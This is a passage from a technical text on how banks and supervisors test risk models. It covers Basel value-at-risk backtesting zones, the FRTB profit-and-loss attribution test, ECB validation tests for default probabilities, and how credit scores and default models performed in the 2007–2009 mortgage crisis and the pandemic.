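Lewis's bands for the PSI have no fixed error rate. Under the Basel rules, however, the bank and its supervisor know in advance how often a correct model will fall in each zone and how each count of exceptions will affect the bank's capital requirement.

### After a yellow result

A yellow result leads to an inquiry into its cause. The 1996 framework gives seven possible explanations in four groups:

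| Group | Examples | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Basic errors | An overseas office reports its positions wrongly, or the software divides by 250 instead of 225 | Apply the add-on, and in severe cases consider banning the model |
| Lack of precision | The model leaves out a risk or uses too few maturity bands | Apply the add-on if the model is more prone to this than others |
| Bad luck or unusual markets | A rare event occurs, prices move more than expected, or they stop moving together | May waive the add-on |
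| Trading during the day | The bank takes on a losing position after making the forecast | Consider the add-on |

The bank must show that its model is fundamentally sound, and if it can't, the add-on normally applies. The bank can support its case with separate backtests for each trading unit or at other confidence levels. The Basel Committee said in 1996 that it did not want to penalise banks for bad luck, but it put the burden of proof on them to preserve their incentive to improve their models. In the red zone, the 1996 text makes the add-on automatic except in the most extraordinary circumstances.

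The current text gives supervisors less discretion. In the amber zone, the supervisor "will impose" an add-on, and in the red zone, the supervisor will raise the multiplier automatically or may ban the model. The text also makes some exceptions harder to avoid. Banks now count exceptions twice, once using their actual results and once using hypothetical results that assume the previous evening's positions stayed the same, and the higher count applies. A day on which the bank can't calculate its result or its forecast also counts as an exception.

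The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Under its guide to internal models (ECB, 2026), a bank may withdraw an exception caused by incorrect data, a missing booking or an IT fault, provided that the corrected figures no longer show an exception. A bank may not withdraw an exception because the market moved unexpectedly, because the loss was only slightly above the forecast, or because it has since fixed the flaw in the model.

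### Calibration at a single point

For the backtest, the model in effect gives every day the same 1% probability of an exception, so there is no ranking to check. Counting exceptions tests only overall calibration, and only for this one type of event.

A model can therefore pass without distinguishing risky days from safe ones. Suppose a bank's forecasts are so high on 200 calm days that exceptions never happen, but so low on 50 volatile days that each day has a 5% chance of an exception. The bank still averages 2.5 exceptions and has a 90% chance of staying green, slightly higher than with a correct model. Yet on volatile days, when the forecast matters most, exceptions are five times as common as they should be.

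The count also ignores the size of losses. If the forecast is $10 million, a loss of $11 million and a loss of $100 million each count as one exception, although the 1996 framework advises supervisors to worry more about the larger one. A companion chapter of the current rules, also titled *Internal models approach*, bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. But the official backtest still counts exceptions to value at risk, so it doesn't directly test the figure that determines capital.

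The ECB wants banks to fill these gaps in their own validation. It recommends a test of the whole forecast distribution, in which the bank calculates each day what share of the distribution lies below the actual result. For example, a loss equal to the 99% value at risk gives 0.01. If the forecasts are right at every level, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1 over time. The ECB also recommends that banks backtest expected shortfall directly, but leaves the choice of method to them because research on how to do this is still developing.

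### The profit-and-loss attribution test

The current rules add a test for each trading desk that compares two calculations of the same day's gain or loss on the same positions. The hypothetical result uses the bank's official valuation methods. The risk-theoretical result comes from the risk model, which may simplify the valuation or leave out some of the factors that move prices. The test uses separate measures to compare the order and the distribution of the two sets of results. If they differ too much, the model is missing something important about the desk's positions.

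The bank ranks the latest 250 days from worst to best, once by each calculation. The Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The bank also calculates the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two cumulative distributions.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Basel consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | The desk may use its model |
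| Amber | All other results | All other results | The desk keeps its model, but the bank may pay a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | The desk must use the regulator's standardised formula |

Each day contributes 0.004 to a cumulative distribution, so the red limit of 0.12 corresponds to 30 days. A desk is in the red zone if, for some level of profit or loss, the number of days below that level differs by at least 31 between the two calculations.

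Each measure can detect errors that the other misses. If the risk model halved every gain and loss, the correlation would be 1 because the order of the days would stay the same, but for normally distributed results the distance would be about 0.16, well into the red zone. If the model produced the right set of results but assigned them to the wrong days, the distance would be 0 and the correlation would be close to 0.

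Smaller errors of scale can still pass. A model that shrank every result by 20% would have a distance of about 0.05, which is green. If its value at risk were also 20% too low, the bank could expect about eight exceptions a year, so the backtest would probably reveal the problem. Neither test checks whether the bank forecasts larger losses on riskier days. The attribution test's ranking only compares two valuations of what has already happened.

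The Basel text gives p-values of 0.264 and 0.055 for the two distance limits. These are the chances of a gap at least that large between two independent samples from the same distribution. But the two calculations in this test cover the same positions on the same days, so chance differences should be smaller, and false alarms rarer, than with independent samples. The text gives no error rates for the correlation limits, so a bank knows less about its risk of a false alarm in this test than in the backtest.

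A desk can lose its model more easily than it can regain it. A desk in red can use its model again only after it reaches green and meets the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2059* (2022) uses the same numerical limits but splits the amber zone into yellow, for desks that were using their model in the previous quarter, and orange, for desks that were on the standardised formula. Under the amendment in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/878* (2025), yellow desks pass with a possible surcharge, while orange and red desks fail.

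The surcharge offsets part of the capital that the bank saves by using its own models. It equals half of that saving multiplied by the yellow desks' share of the standardised capital for all desks that use models. Suppose these desks would need €100 million under the standardised formula but only €60 million under the models, and yellow desks account for 40% of the €100 million. The surcharge is then 0.5 × 0.4 × €40 million, or €8 million. If every desk were yellow, it would be €20 million, half of the saving.

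### Low power and clustered exceptions

The backtest's main weakness is that a year contains too few exceptions. With four years of data, or 1,000 trading days, the yellow zone would start at 15 exceptions under the same 95% rule. A correct model would leave green about 8% of the time, and a model with twice the intended exceptions would stay in green about 10% of the time, down from 44% with one year of data. But four years is a long time to leave a bad model in use. The Basel Committee chose 12 months to balance the amount of data against the need for regular tests. However, each quarterly recount gives a correct model another chance of a false alarm.

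The limits for individual desks are even looser. A desk loses approval to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, within 12 months. A desk with a true exception rate of 5% at the 99% level, five times the intended rate, would stay within the 12-exception limit 52% of the time. The ECB therefore expects banks to set their own, much lower thresholds for reviewing a desk's model.

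The Basel Committee acknowledged the test's low power from the start. It argued that a clear but imperfect rule was better than relying entirely on supervisors' judgement or giving banks no incentive. That is a reasonable defence of the penalties, but a green result is still not good evidence that a model is sound.

The other main criticism is that the test's error rates assume exceptions are independent, although they tend to cluster when markets become volatile. If exceptions always came in pairs on consecutive days, a model with the right average rate would reach red about once in 115 tests, instead of once in 4,000. The result is also the same whether ten exceptions fall in one month or are spread over a year. The ECB recommends that banks' own validation include Christoffersen's test, which checks whether an exception is more likely after another one.

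The Committee allows a narrow exemption for clustered exceptions. When a major market shift causes many exceptions at once, the 1996 framework lets the supervisor ask the bank to update its model quickly instead of raising its capital requirement. The current *Internal models approach* allows similar relief for trading desks, but only in extraordinary circumstances that affect the whole financial system. A broader exemption would weaken the penalty when loss forecasts that are too low do the most harm.

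Banks can avoid both tests by using the standardised formula for all their trading. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reported in September that Bank of Montreal and UBS had chosen it. FRTB, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, is the Basel reform that introduced the attribution test. In the EU, temporary relief granted in June has done little to encourage banks to use their own models, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). The attribution test is only one of several rules that affect this choice, but it may soon change. A workshop in mid-October discussed possible revisions, and the European Banking Authority could publish recommendations before the end of the year (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*).

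## The European Central Bank's yearly tests of default models

Banks can also use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans that may default, but each rating grade has only one default rate a year. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), a collection of research papers by supervisors, describes ten yearly figures as a long series. The ECB requires the large banks it supervises to validate each approved model every year. Its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) set common tests so that supervisors can compare models and banks. Banks still report the results on a standard template under the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024).

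For probability-of-default (PD) models, the template has separate parts for calibration, ranking and stability. The bank takes the customers who were not in default at the start of the year and counts how many defaulted during it. It leaves out customers it should have rated but did not, and those whose ratings were more than 12 months old at the start of the year or relied on financial statements more than 24 months old. A model could therefore do well in the tests while the bank's rating process was failing, so the ECB also asks how many customers the bank left out.

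### Calibration: the Jeffreys test

The Jeffreys test asks whether a PD is too low, given the number of defaults. Suppose D of a grade's N customers defaulted. The test assumes almost nothing in advance about the true default rate. Given the year's outcomes, the plausible values of that rate then follow a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. The p-value is the share of this distribution that lies below the stated PD:

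p = F(PD; D + ½, N − D + ½)

where F is the cumulative distribution function. If 30 of 1,000 customers default and the PD is 2%, the distribution centres on about 3% and only 1.6% of it lies below 2%, so p is about 0.016. A value this low suggests that the PD is too low. The bank calculates p for every grade and for the whole portfolio.

The test is one-sided and detects only PDs that are too low. If only 5 of the 1,000 customers had defaulted, p would be above 0.999 and the result would look excellent, even though the PD was four times the observed default rate. This suits a supervisor who worries about too little capital, but it does not protect borrowers from paying too much when a model overestimates their risk.

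The bank also has to test the final PD, including any margin it added for caution. If it had raised its estimate from 2% to 2.5%, the same 30 defaults would give a p-value of 0.16. A good result therefore does not show that the bank's best estimate was right.

In small, safe grades, a single default can produce a bad result. With 100 customers and a PD of 0.1%, one default gives a p-value of about 0.02. Even if the PD is exactly right, there is a 9.5% chance of at least one default, so a bank that acted on every p-value below 0.05 would raise false alarms nearly twice as often as it intended.

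### Ranking: the AUC now and at the start

For ranking, the bank compares this year's AUC with the AUC from the model's initial validation:

S = (AUC_init − AUC_curr) / s

where s is the standard error of the current AUC. If the AUC has fallen from 0.78 to 0.75 and s is 0.015, then S is 2. The p-value is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds S, here 0.023, and a low value suggests that the ranking has become worse.

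To find s, the bank gives each defaulter a score, the share of sound customers with a safer grade, counting ties as half. It also gives each sound customer a score, the share of defaulters with a riskier grade. The average of either set of scores is the AUC, and their variances give

s² = (variance of defaulters' scores / number of defaulters) + (variance of sound customers' scores / number of sound customers)

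Few borrowers default, so the first term is usually much larger than the second. In the example of 10,000 loans at launch, the two terms are 0.000107 and 0.000006, which makes s about 0.011. If a portfolio had only 1,000 loans and 20 defaults, spread over the grades in the same way, s would be about 0.055. The AUC would then have to fall by 0.09 before p dropped below 0.05.

The Basel Committee's studies suggest that the normal approximation needs at least about 50 defaults. Banks with fewer may combine three years of data. They first replace each customer's grade with the customer's rank for that year, so that a general rise in risk between years does not distort the comparison.

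The formula treats the initial AUC as exact, although it too is estimated from a sample. If its standard error were also 0.015, S in the first example would be 1.4 instead of 2, and p would be 0.08. The ECB has banks report the variance of the initial AUC, so a supervisor can make this correction.

### Stability: migrations and concentration

The stability tests can be run even if no customer has defaulted. The bank draws up a migration matrix, which shows what share of each grade's customers moved to every other grade during the year. Small moves should be more common than large ones, and the bank tests this for each pair of neighbouring figures. Castermans, Martens and colleagues give an example with six grades, A to F, in *An Overview and Framework for PD Backtesting and Benchmarking*. In an average year, 79% of customers in grade D stayed there, 11% moved down to E and 2% moved down to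 F.

The bank also calculates one summary figure for upgrades and one for downgrades. Each is the total number of grades that customers moved, divided by the most those customers could have moved. With three grades, a customer who moves from low risk to middle has moved one of two possible steps. If every downgrade is of this kind, the figure is 0.5 whether 10 customers move or 1,000, so a supervisor has to look at the matrix to see how many moved.

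The last test checks whether customers have become more concentrated in a few grades. With K grades and a share R_i of customers in grade i, the bank calculates the coefficient of variation, CV = √(K Σ (R_i − 1/K)²), which is 0 when all grades are the same size. It then compares the current value with the one at initial validation:

p = 1 − Φ(√(K − 1) × (CV_curr − CV_init) / √(CV_curr² × (½ + CV_curr²)))

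where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When most loans in the example move into the middle grade, CV rises from 0.37 to 0.99, but p is only 0.23. The PSI for the same change was 1.20, far above the usual limit for rebuilding a model. The reason is that the formula takes its sample size from the number of grades and ignores the number of customers. With three grades and this starting point, no change in the mix of loans could bring p below 0.23, even if all 10,000 loans ended up in one grade. A scale with more grades gives the test more power.

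The table applies the ECB's main tests to the three changes in the loan example.

| Test | Default rates double | Default rates flatten | Most loans in middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys p, whole portfolio | Below 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jeffreys p, low risk | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Jeffreys p, middle | Below 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| Jeffreys p, high risk | Below 0.001 | Above 0.999 | 0.5 |
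| AUC comparison, S | −1.8 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| AUC comparison, p | 0.97 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Concentration p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

Testing by grade is worthwhile because the portfolio test does not detect the flattening at all. The AUC comparison does not distinguish the flattening from the harmless bunching unless the bank replaces the initial AUC with the expected AUC for the current mix of loans. S would then be 0 for the bunched loans and would remain 11.8 for the flattened rates.

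### P-values without pass marks

The 2019 instructions set no pass marks for PD models. Banks report p-values, and the ECB says it will take the limits of the tests into account, particularly for small samples. In its current guide to internal models, the ECB expects each bank to set its own thresholds for at least four areas: backtesting, ranking, stability and overrides, meaning ratings that staff have changed by hand (ECB).

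Castermans and colleagues, several of whom worked at the bank Dexia, propose a set of colours. They express p-values the other way round from the ECB, so that high values are bad. On the ECB's scale their colours would be:

| Colour | p-value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below 0.05 | Possibly a severe problem; the bank may need to re-estimate |
| Orange | 0.05 to 0.10 | Monitor closely |
| Yellow | 0.10 to 0.30 | Early warning |
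| Green | 0.30 to 0.90 | No significant difference |
| Dark green | Above 0.90 | PD probably too cautious |

Dark green marks PDs that are high enough to tie up more capital than necessary, which a one-sided test like Jeffreys does not detect. Such early warnings also produce frequent false alarms, because a correct model has a 30% chance of yellow or worse on any one test. Castermans and colleagues accept that a few bad colours are normal when a bank runs many tests.

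A bank that acts only on red will still often act without cause. With ten grades, all with correct PDs, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The bank could require p to be below 0.005 in each grade, which brings the overall chance back to about 5% but makes real errors harder to find. Alternatively, it could test all grades together. The Basel Committee's studies describe a chi-square test that squares the difference between actual and predicted defaults in each grade, divides it by the variance expected by chance and adds up the results. When the default rates in the loan example flatten, the total is 175, against a 5% limit of 7.8 for three grades. Because the differences are squared, PDs that are too high count as much as PDs that are too low.

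Repeating a test every year makes false alarms more likely. Castermans and colleagues tracked the accuracy ratio, another name for the Gini coefficient, of a rating model covering more than 5,000 customers. It fell from 0.82 in 2000 to 0.75 in 2001, which was a red result, then rose to 0.79 for two years and to 0.83 in 2004. A model whose ranking quality had not declined would still have a 30% chance of at least one red result in the seven years they report. A single red result is therefore a poor reason to replace a model, though it is a good reason to investigate it.

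### Defaults that come together

A more serious problem is that the Jeffreys test treats defaults as independent. In reality a recession hurts many borrowers at once. The usual way to describe this is the one-factor model, in which each borrower's financial strength is

R_i = √ρ X + √(1 − ρ) ε_i

X is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and ε_i is borrower i's own fortune. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The number ρ, called the asset correlation, sets how much the economy matters. A borrower defaults when R_i falls below Φ⁻¹(PD), the level that makes the average default probability equal to the PD. For a given state of the economy, the default rate in a large portfolio is therefore

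Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ X) / √(1 − ρ))

X is below −1.645 in one year in twenty. With a PD of 2% and a correlation of 0.05, the default rate in such a year is at least Φ((−2.054 + 0.368) / 0.975), or about 4.2%. With the same PD and correlation, 30 or more defaults among 1,000 customers would occur in about 18% of years, so the 30 defaults that gave a Jeffreys p-value of 0.016 are unremarkable. A bank that acted whenever the p-value was below 0.05 would act in about 22% of years even if the PD were exactly right.

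The Basel Committee's studies calculate how many defaults it takes to reject a PD of 1% at the 99% confidence level:

| Borrowers | Independent defaults | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 | Correlation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 35 | 49 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 322 | 470 | 755 |

If defaults were independent, a larger portfolio would solve the problem, because the limit would fall from 1.9% with 1,000 borrowers to 1.25% with 10,000. With a correlation of 0.05, it only falls from 3.5% to 3.2%, because adding borrowers averages out individual bad luck but not the effects of the economy they share.

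A bank can build the correlation into its test, as Castermans and colleagues do with the formula above, but it must choose a value. For a PD of 2%, the 95% limit on the default rate is 7.0% at a correlation of 0.20 and 5.3% at 0.10. Castermans and colleagues suggest that banks might halve the correlations in the Basel capital rules, which are deliberately cautious, to make the test stricter. Halving a correlation of 0.20 would make a default rate of 6% fail instead of pass, and one year of defaults is not enough to tell which value is right.

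The Basel studies also examine a test that uses several years of data. It adds up the yearly differences between default rates and PDs and compares the total with how much those differences vary from year to year. This allows for defaults that cluster within a year, provided the years are independent. In simulations with 1,000 borrowers and five years of data, the stated PDs ranged from 1% to 6%, and the true PDs were half a percentage point higher. At the 5% level, the test missed the error 37% of the time when defaults were independent and 86% of the time when they were correlated. A version of the traffic light for PDs, which gives each year one of four colours, missed it 76% of the time in the correlated case, but raised false alarms 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

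The studies conclude that no powerful test of calibration exists, and that correlation between defaults may make one impossible. When a model fails a test that assumes independence, they recommend treating the failure as an early warning that prompts a closer look at the model but does not immediately affect its approval. That seems right, and it explains why supervisors do not attach automatic penalties to PD tests as they do to exceptions in trading.

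### What one bad year proves

For capital purposes, a grade's PD is meant to be a long-run average of yearly default rates. Suppose a grade of 1,000 customers has 15 defaults in each of eight ordinary years and 40 in each of two recession years. The average is 2%, so a PD of 2% is correct. Yet the Jeffreys p-value would be about 0.87 in the ordinary years and far below 0.001 in the recession years. The recession results show that the PD was too low for those years, but they are weak evidence about the average. The results from the ordinary years are also weak evidence, because a bank that had seen only those eight years could have set the PD at 1.5% and passed every time.

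How much the default rate in a grade should vary depends on what the grades mean. The Basel Committee's studies distinguish two kinds of rating system. Point-in-time ratings take the current economy into account, so a recession moves many borrowers to riskier grades while the default rate within each grade stays closer to its PD. Through-the-cycle ratings reflect how borrowers would cope under stress, so borrowers mostly keep their grades in a recession and the default rates within the grades rise.

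A point-in-time model should therefore downgrade many borrowers in a recession, but the same downgrades would be a reason to investigate a through-the-cycle model. A doubling of default rates within grades is more worrying in a point-in-time model than in a through-the-cycle model. Many real systems are somewhere between the two, so a bank needs to state in advance how much it expects each measure to change.

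Raising every probability of default (PD) to match a recession year would replace a correct long-run average with one that is too high. But a lender that needs to set prices or estimate next year's losses needs a second set of PDs that reflect current conditions. A year with more defaults than predicted is much stronger evidence that these PDs are wrong than that the long-run averages are.

### Triggers based on financial consequences

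Like the significance tests for the PSI, these p-values depend on the amount of data as well as on the size of the error. The 2019 template also includes a scale based on the size of the error. The bank's validation staff give each model one of four overall ratings (ECB):

| Rating | Guide to the size of the error |
|---|---|
| 1. Adequate, no deficiencies | No follow-up needed |
| 2. Adequate, minor deficiencies | No significant bias in the risk estimates |
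| 3. Major deficiencies | Possible effect of at least 5% but less than 10% on risk-weighted exposure |
| 4. Severe deficiencies | Possible effect of 10% or more |

Risk-weighted exposure is the sum of a bank's loans, each weighted by its risk, and the capital requirement is a percentage of that sum. For a portfolio with €10 billion of risk-weighted exposure and an 8% requirement, the 5% mark corresponds to €40 million of capital. The scale covers errors in both directions, including overestimates, which the Jeffreys test does not detect.

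Capital rises more slowly than the PD, so these percentages allow larger PD errors than they may seem to. Under the standard Basel formula for corporate loans with a maturity of two and a half years, raising the PD from 2% to 3% increases the risk-weighted exposure by about 12%. If the estimated PD is 2%, the true PD would have to be about 2.4% to reach the "major" level and 2.8% to reach "severe". With 1,000 borrowers, both are well below the 95% limit of 4.2% for correlated defaults, so an error with a severe effect on capital can be too small to prove from one year of defaults.

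A financial threshold can also be set for loss of ranking quality. *The impact of deterioration in rating-model discriminatory power on expected losses*, a paper in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, gives a method for estimating how much a portfolio's expected credit loss rises as the Gini coefficient falls. It then works out how large a fall would breach a bank's own validation standards. The method's simplifying assumptions make it quick to calculate but somewhat less detailed and accurate.

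In the loan example, suppose the bank lends only to the low-risk and middle grades and every default costs the same. When the default rates flatten, the Gini for all applicants falls from 0.452 to 0.173 and losses on the accepted loans rise by 52%. If the rates had moved only about a fifth of the way, losses would have risen by 10% and the Gini would be about 0.40. A bank willing to accept a 10% rise in losses could set its trigger at that Gini. It could detect such a fall with 550 defaults, which would give an S of about 2.5 in the AUC comparison. With 20 defaults it could not, and would have to rely on several years of data or a review of the model's inputs.

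How a fall in the Gini affects a bank's losses depends on how the bank uses the model. If the bank accepted every applicant, the same fall would leave its total losses unchanged. A trigger for the Gini therefore has to be based on a particular decision, such as where the bank sets its cut-off.

### Monitoring and machine learning

The ECB's guide expects banks to tell senior management whenever a model breaches a threshold, decide on a remedy such as recalibration or a change to the model, name the people responsible and set a deadline. It allows up to a year between the end of the data period and approval of the validation results. If a bank assigns a PD in January 2025 and tests it on that year's defaults, it might therefore not approve the results until the end of 2026.

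The July 2025 edition added a section on machine learning, which covers complex models with many parameters but not ordinary logistic regressions. A June 2026 update removed guidance on estimating how far borrowers draw on their credit lines but kept the machine-learning section. The ECB expects banks to validate these models more often than simpler ones if their complexity and risk call for it, and to test them on data from after the training period. Banks should also use methods that show how much each input contributes to a prediction, so they can find out why performance has fallen. They should treat frequent overrides of the ratings by staff as a strong sign that the model's design may be flawed.

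The strictest expectations apply to models that update themselves. A bank has to justify using one, track how each update changes its outputs and watch for drift in its performance. It must also prevent the model from making material changes automatically, and check whether a series of small updates adds up to a material one. A significant change in the order in which the model ranks borrowers counts as material. The yearly AUC comparison can miss such a change, because two versions of a model can have the same AUC but rank individual borrowers differently.

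Banks that buy models from outside suppliers remain responsible for them. The ECB advises such banks to obtain enough information to validate the model on their own customers, and to write into the contract the conditions under which they can demand a change.

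## Credit scores in the 2007–2009 crisis and the pandemic

In a recession many borrowers default together, so one bad year is weak evidence of a long-run PD. It can still show whether a model keeps its ranking while default rates change. The US mortgage crisis is a good test because millions of borrowers had the same kind of credit score. The FICO score runs from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a safer borrower. *Credit Scoring and Loan Default* (Bhardwaj and Sengupta, 2015) stresses that the score ranks borrowers but does not give a PD. Lenders must estimate the default rate at each score themselves, and their estimates can go out of date even if the ranking holds.

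### Default rates by score band

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. FHFA's *Data on the Risk Characteristics and Performance of Single-Family Mortgages* (2010) compares the two companies' loans with mortgages that banks packaged into private bonds. The table shows the percentage of loans, weighted by loan size, that were at least 90 days late or in foreclosure at some point before the end of 2009.

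| Year of loan | Fannie and Freddie: below 620 | 620–659 | 660 and over | Private bonds: below 620 | 620–659 | 660 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 15.3 | 8.9 | 2.9 | 22.3 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| 2005 | 20.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 22.6 |
| 2006 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 10.5 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 39.0 |
| 2007 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 11.2 | 54.4 | 50.6 | 35.6 |

Higher scores still meant fewer bad loans in every row, apart from a small reversal between the two lower bands of private loans in 2006. But the rates of bad loans had risen so much that, among private loans, the best band in 2006 had a much higher rate than the worst band in 2004. A lender that used the 2004 rates as its PDs would have predicted far too few bad loans in every band.

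Comparisons between years need care. The 2007 loans had at most three years to go wrong, which makes their high rates more striking. But FHFA points out that rising house prices and low interest rates let many earlier borrowers refinance before they got into trouble.

The ranking also weakened, although the order mostly held. Between 2004 and 2007, the default rate rose about 3.9-fold in the best band and 2.4-fold in the worst, for both kinds of loan. Over 2001 to 2008 as a whole, the three bands held 32%, 21% and 47% of private loans, from worst to best. With that mix held fixed, the AUC formula for grades gives 0.62 at the 2004 default rates, 0.56 at the 2006 rates and 0.59 at the 2007 rates. For Fannie and Freddie, the figures are 0.64, 0.59 and 0.61. These falls therefore come from the default rates and not from a change in who borrowed. The AUC of the full scores would be different,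 because the three bands leave out any ranking within them.

### Better scores on riskier loans

Bhardwaj and Sengupta examined the ranking more closely, using more than seven million subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit or on riskier terms) made from 2000 to 2006. For each year's loans, they calculated the chance that a borrower would go two years without falling 90 days behind. The table shows how many percentage points this chance rose from one score band to the next.

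| Step up in score | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 540 to 540–579 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 540–579 to 580–619 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 580–619 to 620–659 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 620–659 to 660–699 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 660–699 to 700–739 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 700–739 to 740 and over | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.8 |

Every step is positive, so the order held in bands of this width. The 20-point bands had one small reversal in 2006, between 560–579 and 580–599.

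The gaps narrowed at low scores because lenders increasingly accepted a better score in exchange for riskier terms. In 2000, borrowers whose loans were larger by 10% of the home's value had scores about 3 points higher, other things being equal. By 2006 the difference was about 9 points. Borrowers with somewhat better scores were therefore taking on larger debts relative to the value of their homes, which offset part of the advantage of a better score. When Bhardwaj and Sengupta adjusted for loan terms and local economic conditions, the narrowing disappeared, and they concluded that the FICO ranking had stayed fairly stable.

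Their measure makes the later years look better than they were, because gaps in percentage points widen whenever defaults become more common. When default rates double in the loan example, the gap between the low-risk and high-risk grades widens from 13 points to 26, although the AUC hardly changes. The wider gaps are therefore weak evidence that the ranking improved, though the fact that they stayed positive is good evidence that it held. The adjustment shows that the score still carried information about the borrower, but the lender's losses depend on the whole loan, including its terms.

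Average scores on subprime loans rose over these years, while scores in the general population hardly changed. A lender that watched only the distribution of scores would have thought its new loans were getting safer.

### Default models that predicted too few defaults

Many lenders and rating agencies used models that combined the credit score with other facts about the loan. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) built such a model, a logistic regression on subprime loans from 1997 to 2000. Its inputs included the FICO score, the interest rate and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). They used it to predict defaults within two years on loans from 2001 to 2006.

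The model predicted too few defaults in each of those years, and the error grew. It predicted that about 6.1% of 2004 loans would default, but 13.9% did, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 2.3. The shortfall was 14.7 percentage points for 2005 loans and 25.5 for 2006 loans. It was largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, so a single multiplier or fixed addition might not have corrected every predicted probability of default.

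These are all failures of calibration. Rajan and colleagues come closest to testing ranking in a footnote, where they fit a new regression of actual defaults on predicted ones. Refitting removes any error in the overall level, so the fit depends on how well the predictions separate loans that defaulted from loans that did not. The pseudo R², a rough measure of this separation on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07 for the original model on its own data, about 0.03 for 2001 loans and 0.01 for 2006 loans. The drop suggests a serious loss of ranking quality, but the pseudo R² also depends on the mix of loans and the base rate, and there is no AUC to confirm the loss.

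Their explanation is that lenders had changed how they chose borrowers. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to find out things that are not in the file, such as whether the applicant's job is secure. A lender that plans to sell it gets no reward for this, because investors pay only for what they can verify. As sales to investors grew, the share of variation in interest rates explained by credit scores and loan-to-value ratios rose from 3% in 1997 to almost 50% in 2006. Borrowers with identical data in 1998 and 2006 could therefore carry quite different risks, because lenders in 1998 were more likely to have turned away the riskier applicants. The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics even when the unreported ones were poor.

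Falling house prices, the main alternative explanation, don't fully account for the model's errors. The model already failed on loans made in 2001–2004, even though house prices rose over the two years after those loans. Rajan and colleagues also gave a version of the model the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known, and about half the prediction error remained. From 2003 onwards, the errors were also larger for borrowers who had not documented their income. This fits the original explanation, because lenders had the most to learn about these borrowers from outside the file.

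A lender could have found the problem early, because the two-year outcomes of the 2001 loans were known by the end of 2003 and already showed more defaults than predicted. Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011) reached a similar view in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*. After adjusting defaults for differences in borrowers, loan terms and the economy, they found that loan quality had fallen for six years in a row before the crisis, and that the companies packaging the loans were to some extent aware of it. This result also concerns calibration, because it means that loans with the same characteristics defaulted more often. It does not show whether those characteristics still ranked loans correctly.

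Updating the model would have helped, but not enough. When Rajan and colleagues refitted their model on all earlier years, the shortfall fell to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and 15.1 for 2006 loans. Even these figures are optimistic, because the refitted model for 2006 used two-year outcomes of loans made in 2005, and a lender could not have seen all of those outcomes until the end of 2007.

### Payment holidays and missing defaults

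The pandemic produced the opposite error. US unemployment passed 14% in April 2020, so a model that linked defaults to unemployment would have predicted a great many defaults. But the rate at which banks wrote off credit-card debt roughly halved between early 2020 and late 2021, according to Federal Reserve figures.

State support prevented some defaults by replacing lost income. Payment holidays postponed payments, so borrowers who could not have paid did not miss any. Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines of April 2020, joining a general payment holiday did not in itself count as a default, and banks counted days of late payment against the new schedule. In the United States, the CARES Act required lenders that granted relief to keep reporting an account as up to date if it had been so before. The government also suspended payments on most federal student loans until autumn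 2023, so a clean payment record on such a loan during that time did not show whether the borrower could pay.

The effect on the monitoring measures depends on which borrowers' defaults are missing from the records. In the table, the loan book has the same underlying risks as at launch, but payment holidays hide some of the 550 defaults that would otherwise have happened.

| | No holidays | Half hidden in every grade | 10%, 40% and 80% hidden, from low to high risk |
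|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded defaults by grade | 100, 150, 300 | 50, 75, 150 | 90, 90, 60 |
| Observed / predicted | 550 / 550 | 275 / 550 | 240 / 550 |
| AUC | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.564 |

If payment holidays hide the same share of defaults in every grade, the model's probabilities of default (PDs) look twice as high as they should be, but its ranking looks fine. If the riskiest borrowers use the holidays most, the ranking also appears to get much worse. In either case, the model may be no worse than before. But if the bank responds by halving its PDs, it will predict 275 defaults in the first year after the holidays end, when 550 or more may occur.

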